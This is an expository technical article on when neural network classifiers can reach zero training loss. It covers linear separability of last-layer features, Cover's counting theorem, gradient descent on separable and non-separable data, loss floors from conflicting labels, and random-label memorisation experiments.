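# When deep networks reach zero training loss and when their features are linearly separable

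## Training loss, training error and linear separability

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns one of K labels, such as "cat" or "dog". Training uses a fixed set of n labeled examples and changes the network's weights step by step to lower a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. Much of the theory of deep learning assumes that the loss on the training examples can reach zero. This strong assumption puts conditions on the labels, the size of the network and the training procedure. Because the last layer of a classifier is linear, it also implies that flat boundaries can separate the classes after the earlier layers have transformed the inputs.

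### Features, logits and losses

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, use the usual decomposition of a classifier into a feature map and a linear head. The feature map φ comprises everything up to the last layer and turns an input x into a vector φ(x), whose entries are the last-layer features. The head then computes one score per class,

s_k = w_k · φ(x) + b_k,

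with a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k (the bias) for each class k. These scores are the logits, and the network predicts the class whose logit is highest. Only differences between logits affect the prediction. Adding the same vector to every w_k shifts all the scores equally and changes no winner, a freedom that *Exact Natarajan Dimension of Homogeneous Multiclass Linear Predictors* (2026) uses to set the weights of the first class to zero.

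The most common loss first turns the logits into probabilities. The softmax function gives class k the probability p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j), so that all K probabilities are positive and add up to one. For an example whose correct label is y, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, with the natural logarithm. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(s_y) gives an equivalent form:

loss = log(1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(−(s_y − s_k))).

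This formula depends only on the gaps between the correct logit and the others, which is why *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) treats the gaps as the natural variable for tracking cross-entropy during training. With two classes there is only one gap, and for a linear classifier the problem is then ordinary logistic regression, as Musat and Boumal (2026) show in *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps*.

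Squared loss is computed without the softmax, as the sum of the squared differences between the logits and their targets, usually 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. With two classes, one output with targets +1 and −1 is enough. For either loss, the training loss is the average over the n training examples.

### Zero error without zero loss

The training error is the fraction of training examples that the network misclassifies. It depends only on which logit is highest, while the training loss also depends on the gaps between logits, so the two can differ greatly. Suppose that a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 on every example and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, at about 0.099 each. Its training error is zero, but its cross-entropy is 2.21, hardly better than the 2.30 (log 10) from uniform guessing. Conversely, a network that misclassifies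 one example in a thousand, with a loss of 5 on that example and almost none on the others, has a training loss of about 0.005 and a training error of 0.001.

Scaling up all the logits by a common factor changes the loss but not the error, because no prediction changes. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) makes explicit that this scaling lowers the cross-entropy of correctly classified examples and eventually raises that of misclassified ones. The loss may therefore fall late in training only because the logits are growing.

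Squared loss is exactly zero, at finite weights, whenever the logits equal their targets, but cross-entropy is positive for any finite logits because each term exp(−gap) in the formula above is positive. The cross-entropy on an example approaches zero only as all of its gaps grow without bound. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) has a short proof for a classification task without label noise, showing that zero is the greatest lower bound of the loss and that a sequence of weights approaches it exactly when every gap diverges. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step downhill on the loss, can produce such a sequence. On linearly separable data, with a small enough step size, gradient descent on a linear classifier sends the cross-entropy to zero while the norm of the weights and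 all the gaps go to infinity.

For squared loss, interpolation means an exact fit to every training target. For cross-entropy, it means that the network classifies every training example correctly and the loss is close to zero. Chatterji, Long and Bartlett (2021) use the term in roughly this sense in *When Does Gradient Descent with Logistic Loss Interpolate Using Deep Networks*. They stress that the logistic loss is "qualitatively different" from squared loss, because driving it to zero requires the weights to move infinitely far from their initial values.

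In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) recorded training error and training loss for image networks trained on 7,000 small photographs: 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs, and 1,400 automobiles randomly labeled "cat" or "dog". With squared loss, the larger and deeper networks learned the random label of every automobile, but after 1,500 passes through the data their training loss was still positive and falling. In separate runs with cross-entropy, five architectures of about 2.7 million weights each also fitted all the random labels, and the loss kept decreasing afterwards as the gaps between class scores widened. They warn against conflating correct classification with exact interpolation.

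### How small a loss guarantees zero error

Since a small average can hide a few mistakes, it is useful to know when it cannot. Take an example that the network misclassifies. Some wrong class then has at least as much probability as the correct one, and the two together have at most 1, so the correct class has at most 1/2. The cross-entropy of that example is therefore at least log 2, about 0.693. If the training loss is L, the n individual losses add up to nL, and the number of mistakes is at most nL / log 2. Whenever

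L < (log 2)/n,

that number is below one, which means that the network classifies all n examples correctly.

The same threshold follows from the identity, given in the paper by Musat and Boumal, that exp(−nL) equals the product of the n probabilities the network gives to the correct labels. If L is below (log 2)/n, this product exceeds 1/2, and so does each factor, because no factor is larger than 1. The constant is the best possible, because the average loss is just above (log 2)/n when one example has its probability split evenly between the correct class and a wrong one and the other n − 1 examples have almost no loss.

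For MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, the threshold is about 0.0000116. Even a training loss of 0.001 is compatible with as many as 86 mistakes. It is also compatible with none, because the condition is sufficient but far from necessary, as the ten-class network with probabilities of 0.11 illustrates. If every logit gap is at least g, the loss is at most log(1 + (K − 1)exp(−g)), a bound that Musat and Boumal use in their proof. With ten classes and 60,000 examples, gaps of 13.6 on every example are therefore enough to bring the loss below the threshold.

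### Linear separability

A network with given features can reach zero training error exactly when some linear head classifies those features without a mistake. *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (Hajnal, 2026) defines two classes as linearly separable if there are a vector w and a constant b such that w · x + b is positive for every example of one class and negative for every example of the other. This means that a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, runs between the classes. For a finite set of points, such a boundary exists exactly when the convex hulls of the two classes, the smallest convex shapes that contain them, do not meet.

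Linear separability has two natural definitions when there are three or more classes, and *Bandit Multiclass Linear Classification* (Beygelzimer, Pál and colleagues, 2019) gives both. Data are weakly linearly separable if there is a linear score for each class such that the correct class scores highest on every example. They are strongly linearly separable if, for each class, a single hyperplane separates it from all the others. The weak definition is standard in multiclass theory and matches how a network makes its predictions, so "linearly separable" without a qualifier refers to it. The two definitions are equivalent for two classes. With three or more, strong separability still implies weak separability, but not the reverse, as *Benign Overfitting in Multiclass Classification* (2021) also notes.

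Three points on a line are enough to show why. Suppose the training set has one example at each of x = 0, 1 and 2, and the example at x = k belongs to class k. Suppose class k has the score 2kx − k², which is linear in x. This score equals x² − (x − k)², so the class whose point is nearest to x always has the highest score.

| Point | Score of class 0 | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
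| x = 0 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| x = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x = 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The points 0, 1 and 2 each have their own class, so they are linearly separable. But no threshold on the line puts the middle point on one side and both its neighbours on the other. If ax + b is negative at 0 and 2, it is also negative at 1, because its value there is the average of the other two.

When all the scores for the same points are multiplied by a factor c, the mean cross-entropy is 0.40 at c = 1, 0.16 at c = 2, 0.0089 at c = 5 and 0.00006 at c = 10. The training error is zero throughout, even at c = 1, where the loss is above (log 2)/3, about 0.23, the level below which zero error is guaranteed. Squared loss with targets 1 and 0 cannot approach zero on these points, because no linear score is 1 at the middle point and 0 at the points on either side. The best linear fit gives class 1 a constant score of 1/3, leaves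 all three classes tied at x = 1, and has a mean loss of 1/3. An exact fit would separate each class from the rest at a threshold of 1/2, so it requires the stronger kind of separability.

Raw data can fail both definitions. Hajnal tested the MNIST training images, using pixel values as features, and found that 38 of the 45 pairs of digits are linearly separable. The seven exceptions are 4 and 9, 7 and 9, and every pair among 2, 3, 5 and 8 except 2 and 5. No digit is linearly separable from all the others together, although 0, 1 and 6 are each separable from every other digit individually. The seven inseparable pairs also rule out a highest-score fit, because if ten linear scores classified every image correctly, the difference between the scores for 3 and 5 would separate the 3s from the 5s. A linear classifier on the pixels therefore cannot reach zero training error on MNIST, and a deeper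 network that does reach it does so because of its feature map.

Separability either holds or fails, and the margin measures by how much. The margin on a single example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and the margin of a data set is the smallest margin over its examples. Doubling the weights doubles every margin, so margins are comparable only at a fixed scale. Musat and Boumal therefore limit the overall norm of the weights to 1. In the three-point example, the margin is 1 and the weights, including biases, have norm √37, so rescaling the weights to norm 1 gives a margin of about 0.16. Subtracting the average weight vector from those of all three classes leaves every margin unchanged before rescaling but shrinks the norm, which raises the rescaled margin to about 0.24.

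Linear separability is a property of a network's features and does not depend on its output layer. Lanzillotta and colleagues report that when a network trained on a sequence of tasks loses accuracy on the early ones, a new linear classifier fitted to the frozen last-layer features does markedly better on those tasks than the network's own output layer. The features therefore still contained linearly usable information about the old tasks that the output layer no longer used.

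### Three questions about zero training loss

Theorists care about zero loss because many of their results start from it. The theorems in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025), for example, assume that the loss falls below a threshold, which is called a separability condition, and describe training only after that point. Chatterji and colleagues write that gradient descent "routinely finds" solutions with near-zero loss, which is also puzzling because it starts from a random point and the loss surface is not convex.

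Whether a particular network can reach zero training loss depends on three conditions, which call for different kinds of evidence. First, the labels must permit it. If the same image occurs twice with different labels, no function of the image fits both, however large the network. Second, the network must be able to express the fit, which depends on its size and architecture, and on whether some setting of its weights makes the last-layer features linearly separable. Third, training must find suitable weights. Even if they exist, gradient descent may not reach them in the time available, or at all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) arranges deep learning theory under four headings, the first two of which are expressive capacity and optimisation. The third is generalisation, which concerns performance on new inputs and is not determined by zero training loss alone.

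## Why zero cross-entropy requires linearly separable features

Linear separability of the last-layer features determines both whether a linear head can reach zero training error and how low the cross-entropy can go. If the n feature vectors are fixed and only the linear head varies, the training loss can get arbitrarily close to zero when the features are linearly separable, but it cannot fall below (log 2)/n when they are not.

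### The proof in both directions

Suppose that a head with weights w_k and biases b_k gives the correct class the highest score on every example. The training set is finite, so the smallest logit gap γ is positive. Multiplying all the weights and biases by a factor s multiplies every gap by s, and therefore

loss ≤ log(1 + (K − 1)exp(−sγ)) ≤ (K − 1)exp(−sγ).

The right-hand side tends to zero as s grows. Scaling the weights by s = log((K − 1)/ε)/γ brings the loss to at most ε, so the weights need to grow only logarithmically in 1/ε, though they must grow faster when the gap γ is small. For the three points on a line, where K = 3 and γ = 1, the first bound at s = 10 is 0.00009 and the actual loss is 0.00006.

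For the converse, suppose that the features are not linearly separable. Then every linear head scores some wrong class at least as high as the correct one on at least one example, so its training loss is at least (log 2)/n. The lowest loss that a linear head can approach is therefore zero if the features are linearly separable and at least (log 2)/n if they are not.

A deep network's features change during training, but the argument applies to the features at any given step. If the training error is zero at that step, the network's head is a linear map that classifies every training example correctly. The last-layer features are therefore linearly separable, and fitting a new linear classifier to them on the same training set adds no information about separability. The converse does not hold at a given step, because the features may be separable while the current head still makes mistakes.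 The scaling argument also requires that the head's weights can grow freely, which a penalty on large weights prevents.

These results apply only to the training inputs, not to new ones. The training vectors may be separable because the labels follow a pattern in the features, or merely because the vectors have many dimensions.

### Separability from dimension alone

If n feature vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least n dimensions, a linear map can send them to any targets whatever. A linear head then fits every possible labeling, with any number of classes. For larger n, the information theorist Thomas Cover counted in 1965 how many two-class labelings a hyperplane through the origin can separate. His theorem assumes that the points are in general position, which means that any d of them, or all of them if there are fewer than d, are linearly independent. Of the 2ⁿ labelings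 of n such points in d dimensions,

N(n, d) = 2 Σ C(n − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1,

are separable, where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects out of n − 1.

The proof adds one point at a time. Each separable labeling of the first n points remains separable with at least one label for the new point. Both labels work exactly when some hyperplane through the new point separates the old points according to that labeling. Projecting the data along the new point removes one dimension, so both labels work for N(n, d − 1) of the labelings. Hence N(n + 1, d) = N(n, d) + N(n, d − 1), the same recursion as in Pascal's triangle, and the formula follows by induction.

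For d = 10 the count gives:

| Points | Separable labelings | All labelings | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 100% |
| 20 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 | 50% |
| 30 | 32,979,092 | 1,073,741,824 | 3.1% |

The fraction equals the probability of at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin, so it is exactly one half at n = 2d. For large n, *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* approximates it by ½[1 + erf(d√(2/n) − √(n/2))], where erf is the error function. Even at n = 30 and d = 10, this gives 3.4%, close to the exact value. The drop around n = 2d becomes steeper as the dimension grows. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly every labeling of 1,800 points is separable, but only about one in 100,000 labelings of 2,200 points is. Adding a bias, which lets the hyperplane miss the origin, has the same effect as adding one dimension.

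Two MNIST digits together have about 12,000 training images with 784 pixels each, or about fifteen images per dimension. By Cover's count, a random labeling of that many points would be separable with probability below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, and points that are not in general position have even fewer separable labelings. Yet Hajnal found that most pairs of digits are linearly separable, so their labels must depend strongly on the pixels. When there are more dimensions than examples, separability is not evidence of such a dependence. Chatterji and colleagues use this regime to explain why very wide networks are easy to fit. If no two training inputs coincide, a wide network with random weights very probably puts their last-layer features in general position. Once the width far exceeds n, those features are separable before any training, by Cover's result. They would be separable even if the labels were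 random, in which case no classifier could beat chance on new examples.

### Labels that depend on the features

Cover's threshold of two examples per dimension applies when the labels are independent of the features. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, derived how this threshold changes when the labels depend on the features. They take n examples with p normally distributed features and draw each label from a logistic model, where label +1 has probability σ(β₀ + x · β) and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Both n and p grow, with p/n approaching a constant κ. The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of finite weights that minimises the training loss, and in this setting it fails to exist essentially only when the data are separable.

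Their theorem gives a threshold h. If κ is above h, the probability that the data are separable tends to one, and if κ is below h, it tends to zero. The change takes place within a band of κ whose width shrinks like 1/√n. The threshold is

h(β₀, γ₀) = min E[max(t₀Y + t₁YX − Z, 0)²],

where the minimum runs over all real t₀ and t₁. X and Z are independent standard normal variables, Y is a label that equals +1 with probability σ(β₀ + γ₀X), and γ₀ is the standard deviation of x · β, which measures how strongly the features influence the label. When β₀ and γ₀ are both zero, the quantity t₀Y + t₁YX − Z is symmetric about zero, so the expectation is half its mean square, (t₀² + t₁² + 1)/2. Its minimum is 1/2, and this recovers Cover's threshold.

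The threshold falls as either parameter grows in size, and approaches zero as the signal becomes infinitely strong. More informative features or more imbalanced classes therefore make more examples separable in the same number of dimensions. If 90% of the labels belong to one class and the features are uninformative, h is 0.255, or about 3.9 examples per feature instead of two. Candès and Sur checked the threshold in simulations with 4,000 examples, using linear programming to test for separability. With 90% of labels in one class, the data were never separable for κ below 0.24 and always separable above 0.28. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the phase transition to a wider range of two-class models and feature distributions.

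Labels in this model are random even given the features, so a classifier that uses the true coefficients misclassifies some examples. Above the threshold, a linear classifier can still fit every training label, including those that were less likely given the features.

### How gradient descent approaches zero

That a separating head exists leaves open how fast training finds one and how fast the loss then falls. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* answers this for two classes and small fixed steps. After t steps the weights are

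w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y(ŵ · x) ≥ 1 on every training example and label y = ±1. It points in the direction of the largest margin. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set. The norm of the weights therefore grows like log t, and the loss falls like 1/t.

One weight is enough to see both rates. Take x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1, and predict the sign of wx. Each example has the loss log(1 + e^(−w)), which has slope −1/(1 + e^w). In the limit of small steps, with t now standing for the number of steps times the step size, training follows dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w). Starting from w = 0, this integrates to

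w + e^w = t + 1.

| t | w | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.107 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.0103 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.00101 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.000001 |

For large t the exponential dominates the left-hand side, so w is close to log t and the loss is close to 1/t. The training error is zero as soon as w is positive.

With more than one weight, the direction matters too. The contribution of an example with a large margin m to the gradient is scaled by about e^(−m). As all the margins grow, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient, and each step increases those margins most. The direction of w(t) therefore approaches that of ŵ, but the error shrinks only like 1/log t, because the bounded remainder is divided by a norm that grows like log t. Halving the error requires roughly squaring the number of steps. The limiting direction also depends on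 the optimiser. In the paper's experiment, Adam, which adapts the step size of each weight separately, reached zero training error without converging to the largest margin.

The theorem extends to K classes with cross-entropy for almost every separable data set, and it applies to the last layer of a network once the features are separable and no longer change. Later results on margins cover whole deep networks under further assumptions. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* reports the same pattern for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, the training error fell from 4% to zero, and the weight norm rose from 13.6 to 27.5. On validation images, the error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the growing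 weights produced larger logits, which raise the loss on every image that the network still gets wrong. The training error was zero by the 2,000th pass, but even the final training loss was above (log 2)/n, which is 0.000014 for 50,000 images.

### Large steps

When the loss falls at a rate of 1/t, reaching one in a million takes on the order of a million steps. Larger steps can be much faster. In the one-weight example, the first step from w = 0 moves the weight to half the step size, so a step size of 40 brings the loss to about 0.000000002 in one step. On most data sets, a large step overshoots for some examples, and the loss oscillates before it settles. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that on separable data gradient descent still drives the loss to zero at a rate of 1/t for any constant step size. A year later, Wu and colleagues showed that a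 step size proportional to the planned number of steps T reduces the final loss to the order of 1/T².

The length of the oscillating phase limits how much a large step size can help. Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, proved that in two dimensions this length stays bounded however large the step size. The weights can keep missing the region of low loss only by jumping across it, and each jump also moves them further along the direction of largest margin by at least a fixed proportion. They conjectured the same bound for higher dimensions, but Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, disproved this. For a fixed number of examples and a small enough fixed margin, the longest oscillating phase over all data sets grows like (log η)^min(n−2, d−2), where η is the step size,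 n is the number of examples and d is the dimension. In their hard cases, different examples dominate the updates in turn, and the loss can keep oscillating after every example is correctly classified. This growth is still slow, and Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, showed that gradient descent with a step size of 1/ε reaches a loss of ε within a number of steps that grows only as a power of log(1/ε).

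Musat and Boumal obtained a stronger guarantee for a fixed data set with any number of classes. If the inputs have norm at most 1 and weights of norm 1 achieve a margin γ, gradient descent from zero reaches any target loss, however small, in the same number of steps, at most 4n/γ² + 1, as long as the step size is large enough. To see why, divide the weights by the step size. As the step size grows, training on these rescaled weights becomes a version of the perceptron, a 1958 algorithm that changes the weights only in response to examples whose correct class does not score higher than every other class. The perceptron stops after finitely many steps, with weights that classify every example correctly. The actual weights are these weights multiplied by the step size, which serves as the factor s in the scaling argument. This result is compatible with that of Wen and colleagues because their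 worst data set may change with the step size, whereas Musat and Boumal fix the data first and let the required step size depend on them.

Other schedules change the step size during training. *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that gradient descent reaches an arbitrarily small loss after about 1/γ² steps when the step size adapts to the current loss. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) proves exponentially fast convergence, without an oscillating phase, for step sizes that increase on a preset schedule. All of these theorems concern linear classifiers on fixed separable features, but in a deep network the same large steps would also change the features.

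### Data that are not fully separable

Add to the one-weight example a third point, at x = 1 with label −1, which contradicts the first. The training loss becomes

[2 log(1 + e^(−w)) + log(1 + e^w)]/3,

with slope σ(w) − 2/3. The slope is zero at w = ln 2, where the loss is 0.637. A larger weight would still lower the loss on the first two points, but it would raise the loss on the third by more. One contradiction has moved the best weight from infinity to 0.69, and no amount of training brings the loss below 0.637.

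Gradient descent with large steps is also no longer guaranteed to converge. Meng, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, study a family of toy data sets that includes this one. The minimum becomes unstable once the step size exceeds 2 divided by the curvature of the loss there. The curvature here is 2/9, so the critical step size is 9. With a step size of 12, starting from w = 0, gradient descent eventually alternates between w = −0.47 and w = 2.91, where the loss is 0.80 and 1.02, both above the initial 0.693. Meng and colleagues also construct data sets on which gradient descent can get stuck in a cycle at step sizes below the critical value, depending on where it starts.

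Many data sets are partly separable. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, show that every two-class data set splits uniquely into a separable portion and a remainder. An example belongs to the separable portion if some weight vector classifies it strictly correctly and puts no other example on the wrong side, although others may lie exactly on the boundary. The sum of these vectors, one per example, classifies the whole separable portion correctly and leaves every remaining example exactly on the boundary. Any vector that classifies one of the remaining examples strictly correctly must misclassify another. The loss on the remainder therefore has a finite minimiser v̄, unique within the space that the remaining examples span.

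Under gradient descent, the weights converge to v̄ within the span of the remainder. In the perpendicular directions, their size grows like log t and their direction approaches that of ū, the largest-margin separator of the separable portion, so the weights follow the ray v̄ + rū as r increases. The loss on the separable portion goes to zero, and the total loss approaches the minimum over the remainder alone, with a gap of order (log t)²/t for constant steps of at most 1. The loss can therefore approach zero only if the remainder is empty. In one of Ji and Telgarsky's examples, two discs of points from opposite classes touch at a single training point at the origin. Every linear score without a bias is zero there, so this point always has a loss of log 2, and the average loss approaches (log 2)/n, the smallest value possible for data that are not separable. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit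 Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, finds a similar split for next-word prediction, where the loss approaches the entropy of the data instead of zero.

Adding a bias b to the contradictory example produces the partly separable case. The two points at x = 1 have the same score, w + b, and opposite labels, so their combined loss reaches its minimum of 2 log 2 when w + b = 0. The point at x = −1 has score b − w and label −1, so its loss goes to zero as w − b grows. Gradient descent sends w to plus infinity and b to minus infinity while their sum stays at zero, and the training loss approaches (2 log 2)/3, or 0.462. The weights diverge just as they do on separable data, so a growing weight norm does not show that the loss is approaching zero.

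## Conflicting, wrong and random labels

Training points with the same input but conflicting labels set a lower limit on the training loss, called the loss floor. This limit depends on the data and the loss function but not on the network. In the last example below, two training points had the same input and opposite labels, so a larger network could not have brought the training loss below 0.462.

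### The lowest loss that the labels allow

A network without internal randomness gives identical inputs identical outputs. Suppose that an input occurs m times in the training set and that a fraction q_k of its copies carry label k. If the network gives class k the probability p_k, the average cross-entropy over these copies is

−Σ q_k log p_k = H(q) + Σ q_k log(q_k / p_k),

where H(q) = −Σ q_k log q_k is the entropy of the labels. The last sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when p equals q. The copies therefore cost at least H(q) each. Weighting every distinct input x by its number of copies m_x gives the floor for the whole training set:

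floor = (1/n) Σ m_x H(q_x).

This quantity is the empirical conditional entropy of the label given the input. It is zero exactly when no input occurs with two different labels.

If an input occurs ten times, with label A on seven copies and label B on three, the entropy of its labels is −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3, or 0.611 nats (the unit of entropy under the natural logarithm). The total cross-entropy loss on the ten copies is therefore at least 6.11. The loss reaches this minimum when the network gives A a probability of 0.7, which corresponds to a logit gap of log(7/3), about 0.85. The average loss per copy rises to 0.693 if that probability is 0.5 and to 1.39 if it is 0.99, so the gap cannot grow without bound as it does on separable data. Any network also misclassifies at least three of the copies. In a set of 50,000 images with no other conflicts, these ten copies alone keep the average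 training loss at or above 0.00012.

The smallest possible conflict is a single pair of identical inputs with different labels, which adds at least 2 log 2 to the total loss. Any conflict therefore keeps the mean loss at or above (2 log 2)/n, twice the level below which zero error is guaranteed. Depth does not help, because identical inputs have identical features in every layer. If their labels differ, their last-layer features cannot be linearly separable.

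For squared loss, the best output for a repeated input is the average of its targets, and the lowest possible mean squared error is the variance of those targets. With targets of +1 for A and −1 for B, the best output for the ten copies is 0.4, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.84. Mücke and Steinwart (2019), in *Global Minima of DNNs*, note that for squared loss, and for two common classification losses, the lowest possible training loss is positive if and only if the data contain the same input with different labels. They call a predictor interpolating whenever it attains that lowest value, even a positive one. This definition is broader than an exact fit, though the two coincide for squared loss when the data have no conflicts.

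### Why wrong labels leave the floor at zero

The formula for the floor does not depend on whether the labels are correct. Swapping "cat" and "dog" throughout a training set, or drawing every label at random, would leave the floor at zero as long as no two images were identical.

The empirical conditional entropy of random labels is zero when the training set contains only one draw per image. The process that generates the labels still has a high entropy. If it gives each image one of ten labels with equal probability, its conditional entropy is log 10, or about 2.30, and no classifier can have a lower expected loss on new images.

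Random labels must stay fixed for the training loss to approach zero. If someone redrew them before every pass through the data, each image would eventually appear with all ten labels, and the average loss over many passes could not fall below 2.30. Two photographs that differ in only one pixel can have different labels without raising the minimum possible loss, but a network that fits both must change its output sharply between them.

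### The experiments with random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether standard image networks can fit labels that have nothing to do with the images. They used CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, and ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. In one set of runs they replaced each CIFAR-10 label with a random class with probability p, up to p = 1, where every label was random. In others they kept the labels and changed the images by shuffling the pixels the same way in every image, shuffling them differently in each image, or replacing them with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance.

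The networks were small versions of two convolutional designs, Inception and AlexNet, and fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate schedule and other settings the same for true and random labels. Without data augmentation or a penalty on large weights, they obtained these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Weights | Training, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, true labels | Test, random labels |
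|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 82.00% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0% | 99.82% | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 52.39% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0% | 99.34% | 50.51% | 10.61% |

Training on random labels barely changed training accuracy, but test accuracy was about 10%, the chance level for ten classes. Zhang and colleagues write that AlexNet and the fully connected networks all converged to zero loss, which is slightly too strong. One network's training accuracy was 99.34%, which leaves about 330 images misclassified. Each adds at least log 2 to the total cross-entropy, so that network's average training loss was at least 0.0046. The perfect fits also imply that CIFAR-10 has hardly any exact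 duplicates, because random labeling would give conflicting labels to about nine in ten duplicate pairs.

The Inception network also fitted the shuffled and purely random images. Training error reached zero at every level of label corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as more labels were corrupted. Training on random labels took longer by only "a small constant factor". The loss hardly moved at first and then fell quickly. Very wide networks show a similar slowdown, because random labels lie largely in directions that gradient descent fits slowly. The network started converging sooner on random pixels than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images lie farther apart than photographs from the same class, which makes arbitrary labels easier to assign.

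On ImageNet, a larger Inception network did not fit random labels completely. It reached 95.20% training accuracy, against 99.53% on the true labels, and misclassified about 61,000 images. Accuracy on random labels fell to 87.81% with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and was 91.18% with both weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Zhang and colleagues had not tuned the settings for random labels and thought that doing so would probably close the gap. The network therefore memorised more than a million random labels but did not interpolate the training data. On CIFAR-10, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random labels with weight decay, but AlexNet failed to converge.

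Later experiments, including those of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová with randomly labeled automobiles, agree on the main point. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues republished their paper as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* and added a survey of newer work, which found that fitting noisy examples need not harm performance on new ones. But fitting them may also harm performance badly, since Mücke and Steinwart proved that the same wide architecture can contain one interpolating network that predicts as well as possible in the limit of many examples and another that predicts as badly as possible.

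### Clean examples first

The order and speed with which a network fits its training examples depend on the data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes from the randomisation test that the optimisation method is "insensitive to properties of the data", which is a fair description only of whether training succeeds. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 after randomising between 20% and 80% of the labels. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, and then declined. The networks had fitted the examples whose labels followed a pattern before they fitted those with random labels.

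In a second measurement with a similar result, Arpit and colleagues measured the share of validation images for which a small change in the pixels could alter the predicted class. This share was much higher for networks fitted to random labels than for those fitted to real ones, which suggests that the boundaries between classes became more intricate. They also trained a network for a single pass over the data from each of 100 random starts. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time. With random noise as input, examples differed in how often they were classified correctly by no more than chance would produce.

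Suppose that 40% of the labels in a ten-class set are replaced by a uniformly random class. Among images of cats, 64% then still carry the label "cat", because some replacements happen to be correct, and each of the other nine labels appears on 4%. A network that has fitted only the pattern, so that it recognises cats but cannot tell one cat from another, can do no better than predict these proportions. This gives a loss of 1.44 nats, the entropy of the distribution, and a training error of 36%. For such a network, the cats are in effect copies of one input with conflicting labels. The lowest possible loss on the actual training set is zero because its images are distinct, but the network has to distinguish individual images to get below 1.44.

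*Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, gives a related reason why early gradients favour the common pattern. Gradients from noisy examples point in inconsistent directions and partly cancel, whereas those from examples that share a pattern add up. The survey considers the evidence sufficient to conclude that patterns dominate early training and memorisation dominates the later stages. The gradient explanation is more an intuition than a proof. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) had pointed out that the original experiments came without a rigorous explanation.

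Arpit and colleagues also qualify the claim about training time. With the network size fixed, the time to reach 100% training accuracy grew much faster with the number of examples when the inputs were noise than when they were real images. The factor by which noise lengthens training therefore depends on the size of the data set. Dropout slowed the fitting of random labels more effectively than the other regularisers they tried, with little loss of validation accuracy on real data. A network trained with dropout may therefore stop well above zero training loss because of the training method, even though the labels allow a perfect fit.

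### Repeated inputs in real data

When each example has a single label, the floor is positive only if identical inputs have different labels. For example, a photograph may enter a collection twice and get different labels from two annotators. If a set of 50,000 images contained 100 such pairs, the floor would be 0.0028 and at least 100 images would remain misclassified. Coarse inputs make conflicts much more likely. If a medical record contains only a patient's age, sex and one test result, many patients share the same record and some of them will have different outcomes. The number of distinct inputs then stops growing as examples are added, and the floor approaches the conditional entropy of the outcome in the population. The same happens in text when a short passage can be followed by several different words. A single example can also have a positive floor if its target is a soft label,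 meaning a probability distribution over several classes.

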